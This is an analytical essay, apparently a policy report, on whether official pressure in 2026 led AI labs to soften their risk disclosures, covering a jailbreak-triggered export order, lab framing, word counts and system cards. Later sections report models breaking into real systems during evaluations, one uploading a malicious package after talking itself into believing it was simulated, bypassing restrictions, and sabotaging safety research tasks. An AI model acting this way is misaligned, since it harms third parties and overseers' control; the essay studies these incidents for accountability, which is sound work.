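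One remark suggests that candor counted against Anthropic. An administration official complained to Axios that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and had released Fable anyway. Anthropic had said publicly that some jailbreaks were likely, and it believes the same is true of every lab's models. The official may have been thinking of private conversations instead. Even so, a lawyer reviewing the next launch post might well suggest deleting the warning about jailbreaks.

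A Washington policy expert told Fox Business that the administration will take a tough stance when a company leads the conversation on safety and then seems reluctant to address a safety problem. On that view, the warnings also contributed to the order by raising the standard officials held Anthropic to. This is an outsider's interpretation, but it fits the officials' complaints about a lack of seriousness.

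Warnings also lose force because they can serve as marketing. Altman's charge that Anthropic used "fear-based marketing" for Mythos makes sense only if fear helps sell the product. He competes with Anthropic and had reason to belittle its claims, but others have made the same point. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can also advertise how powerful the technology is. Anthropic filed to go public on June 1, when a reputation for building the most powerful model was worth a great deal. Audiences would therefore have reason to discount its warnings even if officials had no power over its models. Keeping Mythos off the general market was more persuasive than a warning alone because Anthropic gave up sales, though scarcity can also be good marketing.

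### Two reasons to say less

The episode could discourage labs from being candid about risk. A lab has reason to give fewer broad warnings about danger if officials treat them as grounds for restricting it, and to call a flaw minor if a report of that one flaw can get a product taken off the market.

The evidence for the pressure to play down flaws is much stronger. Officials consistently cited the jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it, and billions of dollars in the company's expected revenue depended on whether others accepted its description of the jailbreak as "narrow". Anthropic's own tests supported that description, so revenue was not necessarily why the company chose it, but a lab with a truly dangerous flaw would have the same incentive to call it narrow.

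The government would say that labs should learn the opposite lesson from the order, because it punished a company for dismissing a problem. Whether they do depends on what happens to labs that admit a problem. Suppose a lab can either agree that a flaw is serious and take its model offline for three days, or call the flaw minor and keep the model online. If officials don't believe the lab, they ban the model for 18 days, as long as Fable was banned. The expected time offline after calling the flaw minor is then 18 days multiplied by the chance of disbelief. That is less than three days only if the lab is more than 83% sure that officials will believe it, so most labs would admit the flaw and pause.

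If the lab instead expects a voluntary pause to last 10 days, because nobody has published a standard for ending one, it will call the flaw minor when it thinks officials are more than 44% likely to accept this. If it expects the pause to last 18 days, admitting the flaw has no advantage. These figures count only days offline, not reputation or conscience, but they suggest that officials could make labs more candid by promising a short, predictable review to any lab that reports a flaw promptly. A false claim that a flaw is minor is also less likely to fool officials who can test the flaw themselves.

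There is less evidence that the order made Anthropic quieter about danger in general. In the June 30 post announcing Fable's return, the company wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It also predicted more jailbreaks, including some harmful ones. It wrote this on the day Lutnick lifted the controls, while it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos to more partners. But Anthropic was already known for such warnings, and a lab without that reputation might have been more cautious.

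Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that would make the word "minor" less subjective, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has five levels, from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would probably get a 0.

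A shared scale would let outsiders check a lab's judgment, but scores would still depend on which other models the lab used for comparison and would fall as those models improved. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same behavior today would score 0. The draft lets an assessor raise a score but not lower it, and does not specify who that assessor should be.

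### Reporting a competitor's flaw

Amazon probably wasn't trying to sabotage Anthropic. It has invested at least $13 billion in the lab, and its researchers told Anthropic about the jailbreak before Jassy mentioned it to officials. People familiar with Amazon say Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's models, but the government then acted only against Anthropic. Axios didn't name the other five companies that called, so outsiders can't judge whether any of them stood to gain from Fable's removal.

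Rivals could still conclude that a phone call about a flaw in a competitor's product may get that product withdrawn within two days. That makes exaggerating the danger more tempting, especially since officials hadn't published the evidence they relied on. An accused company also has a reason to point at others, as Anthropic did when it named competing models that could do the same things as Fable.

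A lab that accuses a rival also takes a risk, because the standard it helps create may apply to its own next model. Anthropic warned that applying the order's reasoning to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Two weeks later, OpenAI had to limit its own launch. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, said AI users would now expect the government to see future OpenAI and Google models as security risks too. A lab that damages a rival this way may win some of the rival's customers but make others wary of every American model.

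Researchers who find a real but modest flaw may hesitate to tell officials if they think doing so will lead to a worldwide shutdown. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched", and others regretted never getting to use Fable. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could also make labs less open with the government about their models.

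A lab could protect itself from damaging reports by letting fewer outsiders test its models. No public evidence shows that any lab has done this because of the order. Anthropic did the reverse with Fable by opening a program through which security researchers can submit jailbreaks. The company will decide which jailbreaks are significant enough to pass on to the government.

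## Risk statements fitted to the administration's politics

A lab can keep warning about its models while fitting its warnings to the people in office. Suppose tests show that a model helps amateurs make a biological weapon. The lab could misstate the facts by telling officials that the help is slight. It could also report the result accurately but frame the danger as something China might exploit, or report it accurately and signal loyalty by thanking the president for his leadership.

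A lab clearly breaks the standard of independence set out earlier only if it changes the facts to suit the administration. But framing can also mislead, because it influences which facts the lab thinks are worth including.

### Clark, Sacks and Amodei

In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who is frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that the creatures are real. He also made two claims that readers could check: that the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, recorded a jump in signs of situational awareness, meaning that the model sometimes acted as if it knew it was an AI tool, and that AI systems were already writing significant amounts of code for their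 successors. Clark urged the public to force labs to publish what they know about misaligned systems, meaning ones that pursue goals their makers didn't intend.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied on October 14 that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring people to win rules that suited it (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). A week later he wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states (quoted in 404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Neither reply addressed the system card or the code.

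Sacks denied that he was targeting the company. He pointed out that the White House had just approved Claude for government use, and he accused Anthropic of casting itself "as a foe of the Trump administration" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Kirsten Martin, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, offered another reason for the irritation. When one major company accepts regulation, she said, it "makes everyone in the industry look selfish" (*Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings*, 2025).

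Anthropic's chief executive responded on October 21 with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He listed areas of "alignment with the Trump administration", including a Pentagon agreement, praise for the president's AI Action Plan and a summit he had attended with Trump. He twice quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly. He also mentioned that Anthropic hired from both parties and had senior former Trump officials on an advisory council. He countered the charge of "woke" AI by citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found Claude less politically biased than most rivals.

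Amodei described no specific danger from any model. Clark had cited the Sonnet 4.5 system card as a reason for fear, and eight days later Amodei cited the same card as evidence of progress toward political neutrality. Amodei also wrote that developers are "never fully in control" of what their models produce, which is close to Clark's point about unpredictability, but he used it to argue that nobody should infer political bias from a few odd answers.

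The company's policies stayed the same. Amodei defended its support for California's SB 53 and its opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and he repeated its demand for tighter controls on chip sales to China. He withdrew none of Clark's claims, but he used a different frame, included more signs of loyalty, and left out the warning. That is partly because Amodei was answering political accusations, whereas Clark had been speaking to people who already worried about AI. 404 Media thought Amodei wanted to calm investors, which would be a commercial motive, though by its account an official's hostility had unsettled them.

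### The December visit

On December 4, Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic agreed with Trump on "the importance of America and its democratic allies winning the AI race". The company also discussed export controls, on which it wanted stricter rules than the administration did.

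Two days earlier, Anthropic's head of national security had testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) faulted the Biden administration for acting too slowly and praised several of Trump's decisions. Chhabra also testified that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations, and that the AI had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work itself. The focus on China probably made this awkward fact easier to disclose, because the culprit was a foreign adversary.

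The same frame left less room for the dangers that worried Clark. Chhabra listed "misaligned behavior" among the risks of Chinese models and noted that American labs, unlike Chinese ones, usually publish their tests for it. He didn't tell the senators what Anthropic's tests had found. He had a good excuse, since the hearing was about China. But even if every sentence of his testimony was true, a senator who relied on it alone could have concluded that misalignment was mainly a Chinese problem.

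In this setting, Chhabra also asked for less openness than Clark had. Clark had wanted the public to compel disclosure, while Chhabra proposed voluntary standards among allies, under which developers would test models and publish system cards. Chhabra expected allies to prefer American models as a result.

Anthropic didn't become more agreeable after the visit. In January 2026 Amodei said that letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The same month he warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it.

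Amodei came to believe, at least in anger, that flattery affected how officials treated labs. In the leaked memo he wrote after the Pentagon penalized Anthropic, he told staff that one reason for officials' hostility was that "we haven't given dictator-style praise to Trump (while Sam has)", referring to OpenAI's Sam Altman (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater*). He later apologized for the memo's tone and said it didn't reflect his "careful or considered views" (Fortune, 2026). His October statement was much milder than the praise he described, but it suggests that he too thought it was worth showing agreement.

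### Officials' remarks about tone and experts

After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, people close to the administration told Axios that the dispute was partly due to poor communication. One source familiar with the administration's thinking said the two sides "speak in different languages" and that the company had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences". A White House official said the Pentagon dispute was unrelated but involved the same failure to communicate.

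Axios wrote that Anthropic could resolve the problem by making its models impossible to jailbreak, which may not be achievable. Otherwise, a source said, the solution might be what Axios called an attitude fix, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Axios also reported that Anthropic had made matters worse by enlisting a security expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". Chris Krebs, a former federal cybersecurity chief whom Trump had fired, then praised the expert.

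These speakers were anonymous, and some of what they said was substantive. Officials have good reason to care whether a company takes a reported flaw seriously, and a dismissive tone can be a sign that it doesn't. However, an expert's political party has no bearing on whether a jailbreak works.

After such remarks, a lab still can't promise an unbreakable model, but it can choose its outside experts with more political care. Suppose 12 specialists are qualified to judge a flaw at short notice, and eight of them have served under Biden or criticized the president. A cautious lab picks from the other four. If politics is unrelated to technical judgment, the verdict won't be biased on average, but the best of the 12 has a two-in-three chance of being excluded. If the remaining four are also more inclined to agree with officials, the verdict will be biased toward the officials' view. Either way,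 readers can't tell whether the lab chose its reviewer for skill or for political acceptability. Experts who want such work would also have a reason to keep their political opinions to themselves. No public evidence shows that a lab has rejected an expert on these grounds.

Learning to sound more concerned could be harmless. Anthropic could have said "we take this report seriously, and our tests suggest the added danger is small" without being any less accurate. But if officials reward companies for sounding worried, a lab may find it easier to please the government by agreeing that a trivial flaw is grave.

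### What the labs told the White House in 2025

In early 2025 the White House asked for public comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Several labs replied shortly after Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Their replies show how they described their technology to the same officials at the same time. Anthropic (2025) replied on March 6. OpenAI's reply, signed by its global affairs chief, Lehane (2025), and Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) are dated March 13.

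| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers of its own models | "Concerning improvements" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to support biological weapons work | No specific finding; a brief mention of cyber and weapons risks from frontier models | No specific finding; AI "can be misused by bad actors" |
| Main frame | National security and China | Freedom, and a race with the Chinese Communist Party | Global competition and innovation |
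| Gesture to the administration | Commends its energy policy | Opens with a quotation from Trump | Welcomes a shift away from "disproportionate attention to the risks" |
| Request on oversight | Build government capacity to test models | Voluntary partnership and relief from state laws | Federal law overriding state laws on frontier models |

Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, by a columnist whose partner works at Anthropic, counted the word "safety" once each in OpenAI's and Google's replies and never in Meta's. In Anthropic's reply, it found the word only in the name of a federal institute. The count is slightly off, since OpenAI used the word at least three times. It is also a poor measure of candor, because Anthropic barely used the word but gave officials the most specific warning of the three labs in the table. Anthropic also asked the new administration to keep the Biden-era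 AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI's reply to the White House is the clearest case of a lab describing a risk differently to different audiences. Sixteen days earlier, on February 25, the company had published the *Deep research system card*, a safety report on its deep research tool. It wrote there that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that line soon. OpenAI left this out of the reply, but did warn that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek more readily explained identity fraud and intellectual property theft.

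OpenAI didn't hide the finding, since officials could read it in the card, and the White House had asked for policy ideas rather than test results. But Anthropic included its own biology finding in its response to the same request, so OpenAI could have done so too. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason for the omission. It wanted relief from state rules on the security of frontier models, and a warning that its models would soon help amateurs make biological weapons would have weakened its argument for that relief. A company with the same aim might have left out the finding under any president.

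OpenAI kept publishing such findings elsewhere. In July 2025 it classified ChatGPT Agent as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry because the model might help a novice cause severe harm, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). The next section covers whether labs' wording has softened over time.

Google's line about "disproportionate attention to the risks" is an opinion about policy, which a company is free to keep or change. It would be evidence that Google fitted its statements to the administration's politics if Google had told the Biden administration that the attention was about right. Google also asked the government to preserve existing risk-management rules for the government's own use of AI, which is hard to explain if Google simply wanted to please the administration.

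Meta told officials that open models were essential to "win the AI race against China". Platformer objected that the company didn't mention researchers who had used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military. If so, Meta appealed to competition with China but left out a fact about China that undercut its argument. Meta also had a business reason to defend open models, which it already had before the change of government.

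There is too little material to judge xAI, Elon Musk's lab, which is now part of SpaceX. It doesn't appear to have published a reply about the Action Plan. In the October 2025 exchange, Musk sided with Sacks against a prominent defender of Anthropic with the word "Indeed", but he was commenting on a rival's ally, not on risk.

### The White House accord and the investors' warning

By September 2026, all five labs had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact that calls for four layers of controls and auditing. Nvidia also signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", though "project optimism" is the reporter's gloss. On the day of the signing, Trump issued an order replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Sacks said the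 companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

That week, a leaked draft of Anthropic's investor prospectus became public. In it, the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning contrasts sharply with the ceremony, but the two audiences also impose different penalties. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of a prospectus, whereas a guest at the White House faces no such penalty for sounding optimistic. In the earlier model's terms, the penalty for concealing risk is higher with investors.

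Anthropic's private lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 covered AI safety standards and export controls, among other subjects, while OpenAI's lobbyists listed copyright, infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's list included AI transparency and child safety. Anthropic was therefore still raising safety in Washington during the quarter in which export controls led it to take its newest models offline. The filings list only subjects, so they don't show how strongly any lobbyist described a danger.

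### Telling adaptation from distortion

Speakers always adjust to their listeners, and the federal risk communication rules quoted earlier recommend it. A lab can also sincerely share the administration's aims. Anthropic says it gave up significant revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies, and it pressed for chip controls when the administration was loosening them. A lab that only wanted to please officials would have dropped the subject, though Anthropic's motives may be mixed, since chip controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Its praise for the Action Plan may also reflect real agreement. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* noted that many of the plan's recommendations matched the company's own, then asked for stricter export controls and transparency standards. Altman has said it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because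 they dislike who is in power, a view that would make courtesy to an elected government a principle rather than a tactic.

One way to distinguish adaptation from distortion is to compare what a lab wrote about the same finding for different audiences within a few weeks. The lab has only adapted its message if the documents agree on severity, confidence and known failures; otherwise it has distorted the facts for at least one audience. Omissions are harder to classify, and the best guide is whether the missing fact would have mattered to the audience's decision. By that measure, OpenAI's omission in March 2025 was serious, because the biology finding was clearly relevant to officials deciding whether to override state safety laws.

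Dangers that don't fit the administration's favored framing are also worth tracking. Stolen models and foreign hackers fit naturally into a story about competition with China, but a model that deceives its own developers and American workers who lose their jobs to AI don't fit it well. If a lab's system cards keep reporting a danger that fits poorly while its executives stop mentioning it in Washington, the executives are leaving out facts that don't suit the framing.

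The most direct test would compare what a lab tells two governments with opposed politics about the same model. Labs now report serious incidents to California and share models with federal testers, so the evidence for this comparison is probably accumulating. The public can't make the comparison, because California keeps the incident reports confidential and federal officials publish little of what they find.

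## Have labs' warnings changed? The evidence so far

Within ten days of the June 2026 export-control directive against Anthropic, the Financial Times (FT) published a count of how often Anthropic and OpenAI use danger-related words. The count is the most direct public evidence on whether labs have toned down their warnings, but it mostly covers the period before the directive. We have to rely on interviews, incident reports and system cards for what happened afterwards.

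### The Financial Times word count

The Financial Times collected official statements, social media posts and articles by each company or its chief executive. It calculated how often they used terms from its lists, which included "harmful", "dangerous" and "misaligned". It also used sentiment analysis, in which software rates how positive or negative a text is. *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), the FT article carried by Ars Technica, reports that about 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words in 2026 related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 in every 1,000 of OpenAI's.

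| Uses in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk" | 336 | 30 | 11 to 1 |
| "Vulnerability" | 128 | 10 | 13 to 1 |
| "Safeguard" | 121 | 33 | 4 to 1 |

The gap between the companies is poor evidence about whether fear of officials changes what labs say. The Pentagon had already penalized Anthropic in February, and Anthropic still used this vocabulary eight times as often as OpenAI. The two labs may always have differed this much. Causation could also run the other way, since some critics thought Anthropic's talk of danger had led to the June order.

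A change over time would be more informative. The FT found that Anthropic's rate had roughly halved since the same period of 2023, which implies about 10 words per 1,000 then. But much of that fall may predate the powers at issue. Joe Biden was still president in 2023, officials first used a binding power against Anthropic on February 27, 2026, and the June order came at the end of the period the FT counted. Two data points three years apart can't show whether the rate fell steadily or dropped in a single year. Another FT result suggests that Anthropic didn't stop discussing risks when Trump returned to office. A company post from April 2025 about rare behaviors such as sabotage contained about three times as much negative language as Amodei's essay of June 2026.

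The rate of words about risk can also fall while their number rises. Suppose a lab publishes 100,000 words in one year, 1,000 of them about risk. Three years later it has many products to announce and publishes 400,000 words, 2,000 of them about risk. The rate has halved, from 10 per 1,000 words to 5, even though the lab is writing twice as much about risk. The FT noted that Anthropic's language softened as its tools became popular, which fits this explanation, but the company could also have softened its language to protect its growing sales.

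Word counts also don't measure meaning. "The risk is very low" and "the risk is very high" each add one use of "risk". Because the FT's categories include regulation, an essay in favor of a new law can raise a lab's score without describing any danger. When Anthropic writes that Mythos found a vulnerability in someone else's software, a reader may take that as a warning or an advertisement.

### "Walking on eggshells"

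Politico interviewed people in the industry in late June, when Fable was still offline and OpenAI had just limited the launch of GPT-5.6. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that industry representatives said they were afraid to press the White House for clarity about its policy. "It feels like they're walking on eggshells a little bit," said an AI policy adviser who works with major labs. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) adds that the representatives feared officials would respond with export controls or other blunt measures.

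This is good evidence that some well-placed people were afraid. They named the penalty Anthropic had received two weeks earlier, and because they were anonymous, they had little reason to flatter officials. Asking for anonymity also fits the fear they described, though people in Washington often ask reporters not to name them.

The Politico story is much weaker evidence about what labs did. The adviser was describing the labs from outside and didn't identify any statement that a lab had withheld. Readers can't tell how many people expressed the same fear, or whether Politico also spoke to others who felt free to complain. The industry was campaigning for a formal review process, and a story about frightened companies helped that campaign. Most importantly, the interviewees were talking about lobbying, and a lab that hesitates to ask the Commerce Department awkward questions might still publish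 an alarming test result.

Some people criticized the policy under their own names. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents leading AI companies, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process". Dean Ball, a former Trump official who was about to join OpenAI, called the administration's concerns "100 percent legitimate" but thought officials were probably overreacting. As in the Pentagon case, a trade association was more willing to object than its members. The senior executive who called the arrangement "a de facto European-style licensing regime" spoke anonymously.

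### Candor after the June order

Labs published a good deal of damaging information about their own models in the months after the order. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and reported on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during hacking exercises that were meant to be simulated. A misconfigured environment had left the models connected to the internet.

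The report contains details that a cautious lawyer might have removed. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and it continued after recognizing that its target was real. Mythos 5, one of the two models the Commerce Department had restricted in June, uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos 5 had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

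The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, so the company could probably have kept them secret. In the earlier model's terms, s was low, and a lab that mainly feared officials would have had a strong reason to stay silent. Anthropic had some other reasons to publish. OpenAI had just set an example, and the story could have come out anyway once Anthropic had notified the victims. Anthropic also described the incidents in fairly mild terms, as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and setup around a test.

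Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later acknowledged a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that incident on August 4. In September, the company found a fourth case of its own, according to Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder misbehavior, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction on paid data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic left out the organizations' names and some details, partly at their request, and said it planned to publish such reports more often.

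OpenAI's case is harder to explain if fear of officials controls what labs disclose. The company had seen in June that strong hacking ability could delay a launch, yet on August 18 it announced that it was pausing some work because its next model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI said that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first (Axios' *AI+* (2026)). Federal officials now run their own hacking tests, so OpenAI might have had trouble hiding the result from them. That fits the earlier prediction that a lab loses little by publishing what the government already knows.

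Executives also kept issuing warnings. In late July Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow it (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

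Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that by October lawmakers and staff in both parties wanted AI leaders to stop talking about catastrophe and build their products safely. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained to Amodei about "panic-inducing commentary". These complaints could make labs more cautious about giving warnings in the future, but they also show that Anthropic's warnings were still prominent enough to draw a senator's criticism four months after the June order.

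Officials also faulted Anthropic for disclosing too late. Amodei had attended the late-September gathering with Trump without mentioning the incidents on government websites, and the company told officials about them only on October 8, the day before it published. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic answered that it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. The disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). A lab that read only Moreno's letter would conclude that it should say less, but the official's complaint gave labs a reason to tell the government more, and sooner.

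### System cards before and after June

Anthropic offers the closest before-and-after comparison, because it published cards for two versions of the same pair of models, the first just before the June order and the second some months later.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 9) | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 319 pages | More than 200 pages |
| Anthropic's rating of alignment risk | Very low | Low |
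| Hacking ability | Modestly above the April version of Mythos | Strongest of any models Anthropic had released |
| Outside testing | METR, Britain's AI Security Institute, Andon Labs and others | Included METR; the British institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 |

The length of Anthropic's system cards shows no clear trend. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, from April, had 232 pages, according to the blog kingjinsight. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each card, puts the card for those models at 319 pages. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, describes the later card only as "200+" pages. A point release may need less explanation, and Anthropic now puts some of its analysis in separate risk reports.

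Anthropic's system cards continued to report negative findings. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 acknowledged that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals and that internal measurements suggested it knew these were transgressions. It also reported worse responses in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, the day Lutnick lifted the export controls, rated the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Contrary to what the theory of softened warnings predicts, the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low", citing uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents.

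On June 25, while the restrictions on Fable and Mythos were still in force, Anthropic changed its description of alignment risk in the June card's summary from "low" to "very low". The company recorded the change in a public changelog and explained that it was matching the summary to the rating in the body of the card. Anyone who compares versions of the card could mistake the edit for softening under pressure. The FT's method would have missed both this edit and the later increase in the rating, because neither changes the number of risk words.

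A card can also include every finding and still leave a rosy impression. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* highlights a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic had published that result, but the researchers thought the company had given it and other regressions little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. They also criticized Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about test material in its training data.

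This is the best evidence that a lab presented a model as safer than its results suggested. It doesn't link the presentation to the June order, because Anthropic wrote the card before then. Official pressure may still have played a part, since the Pentagon penalties came before the card. However, the researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documents and described the problem as common to the leading labs, which suggests a shared cause.

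Sparse safety reporting also predates the 2026 disputes. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that categories of technical information appeared in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a later audit, compared the three leading labs' most recent cards and research on how well people can detect misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning. It found that OpenAI had reported a notable decline on this measure for GPT-6 Astra, while Google had published detailed results for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic also published scores but defined its terms differently, which makes comparison harder. Two of the audit's authors scored the cards, and nobody scored them independently. The audit also covers a single moment, so it shows that the labs were still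 reporting bad news in the fall, but not whether they were reporting more or less of it than before.

The clearest loss since June is in outside testing, and it came from an official request. Britain's AI Security Institute contributed to the June system card's sections on hacking, safeguards, alignment and the model's reasoning, and it produced the finding about safety research that Simula considered so serious. The White House later requested a delay in British testing, and Mythos 5.1 reached customers without it. Such requests can make a system card less informative even if nobody at the lab is afraid to write frankly.

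### Other reasons to soften a warning

Competition was already leading labs to weaken their promises before the June order. In the last week of February, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might pose catastrophic risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The Pentagon delivered its ultimatum the same week, but its demand concerned military uses of Claude, so competition is the more likely explanation for the change.

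By July the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had concluded that the largest AI companies were weakening key commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic still ranked first in the institute's index, with a C+, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. If fear of officials were the main cause of the weakening, Anthropic should have done worse, since officials had penalized it twice. But the index mainly covers safety practices, and a lab that breaks a safety commitment can still describe the danger accurately.

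Labs also want to protect trade secrets. Amodei and Altman both said in September that they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, and experts responded with a list of conditions (The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026)). A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Such control would keep some bad news from being published regardless of who is president.

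Share offerings make changes in the labs' warnings during 2026 especially hard to interpret. Anthropic filed confidentially for its offering on June 1, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, eleven days before the export-control directive. A change in its language that summer could come from either event. An offering might lead executives to avoid remarks that frighten investors, but it might also lead them to warn more forcefully. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) noted that both companies' safety pledges were resurfacing just as they raised capital. Curi reports that Washington regulators couldn't decide whether the labs released bad news on Fridays and weekends to protect their offerings or because inexperienced teams were handling it.

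Lawsuits give labs another reason to avoid memorable warnings, because a plaintiff can quote an executive's talk of catastrophe against the company. A lab's lawyers might therefore ask for milder language no matter who is in office.

Finally, some people are tired of apocalyptic language. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in June that one Anthropic report had been "the last straw" and urged labs to stop what he called "doom trolling". In January, Amodei had argued against discussing AI risk in a "quasi-religious way" and blamed sensational voices for off-putting language in 2023 and 2024. The FT's comparison starts in 2023, so part of the fall could be a deliberate choice to sound more sober.

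### A study that could separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of softening.

| Cause | What should soften | When | At which labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of officials | Findings that officials act on, such as hacking ability, and criticism of the government | After a sanction, or while a release is under review | Those most exposed to federal power |
| Competition | Promises to delay a release, and details that help rivals | After a rival's advance | Close competitors |
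| Share offering | Executives' alarming remarks, but not the prospectus | Between filing and sale | Those going public |
| Lawsuits | Sweeping statements about catastrophe | After a suit, or once lawyers expect one | Actual and likely defendants |
| Public weariness | Dramatic tone, but not test results | After a backlash | Those with a reputation for warnings |

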